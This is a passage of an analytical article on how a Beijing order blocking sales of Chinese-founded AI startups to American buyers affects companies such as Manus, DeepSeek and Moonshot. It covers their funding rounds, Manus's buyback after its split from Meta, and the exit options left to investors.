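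Semafor, citing The Information, reported that Moonshot and DeepRoute.ai, which makes self-driving software, were considering similar changes after the order. MiroMind, another AI startup, distanced itself from American businesses after Beijing warned founders against transferring talent abroad, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. That warning came in March, before the order.

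These four cases show companies becoming more cautious about foreign ties. They are little evidence about sales to American buyers, the step Beijing blocked, because none of the four companies had announced one. If founders and buyers were now avoiding such sales, most would be abandoned before anyone made an offer, leaving no public record. The lack of well-known cancelled deals is therefore only weak evidence that founders and buyers are carrying on as before.

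Investors kept funding AI startups founded in China after the case. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October with Tencent's support, and that the video generator Kling was considering a $1 billion listing.

However, neither company needed to leave China to attract this money. Their success does not help a founder who wants American investors, and Bloomberg warned in April that the restrictions could cut startups off from the American money behind much of China's venture capital.

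### What Manus's October round adds

Manus is the best example of a company that kept its foreign business after such an order. In August, regulators told it that its operations would not be affected once it had separated from Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Now Finance. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported on the day of the funding announcement that the company's overseas headquarters were still in Singapore, but all 17 jobs Manus advertised that day were in Beijing.

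A person close to the deal told the newspaper that all of the $500 million was new money, which makes it less likely that any of it went towards the buyback. The source called the outcome a win for all sides and thought the authorities could learn from it when dealing with other Chinese multinationals, especially in AI.

Few other startups could repeat Manus's buyback. Manus had large, fast-growing revenue, and its backers could afford the deal partly because Meta had recently paid several of them for the same shares.

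If Beijing reversed the $200 million sale of a company with $5 million in annual revenue after its investors had passed the proceeds on to their own backers, someone would have to find another $200 million to buy the company back. New investors might value it at much less. The buyer would then have to sell at a loss or hold shares it was not allowed to keep.

A startup whose sale Beijing blocks before completion would be in a better position than Manus, because nobody would have to buy it back. O'Melveny suggests that companies consider approaching the NDRC before completing such deals, so if Beijing blocks future sales, it may do so earlier. The startup would still need to show new investors how they could eventually get their money out.

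The October round gave Manus cash, but its investors still need a way to sell their shares, which is how venture funds usually make their profits. A sale to an American company is now unlikely, so the best options left are a Chinese buyer or a Hong Kong listing.
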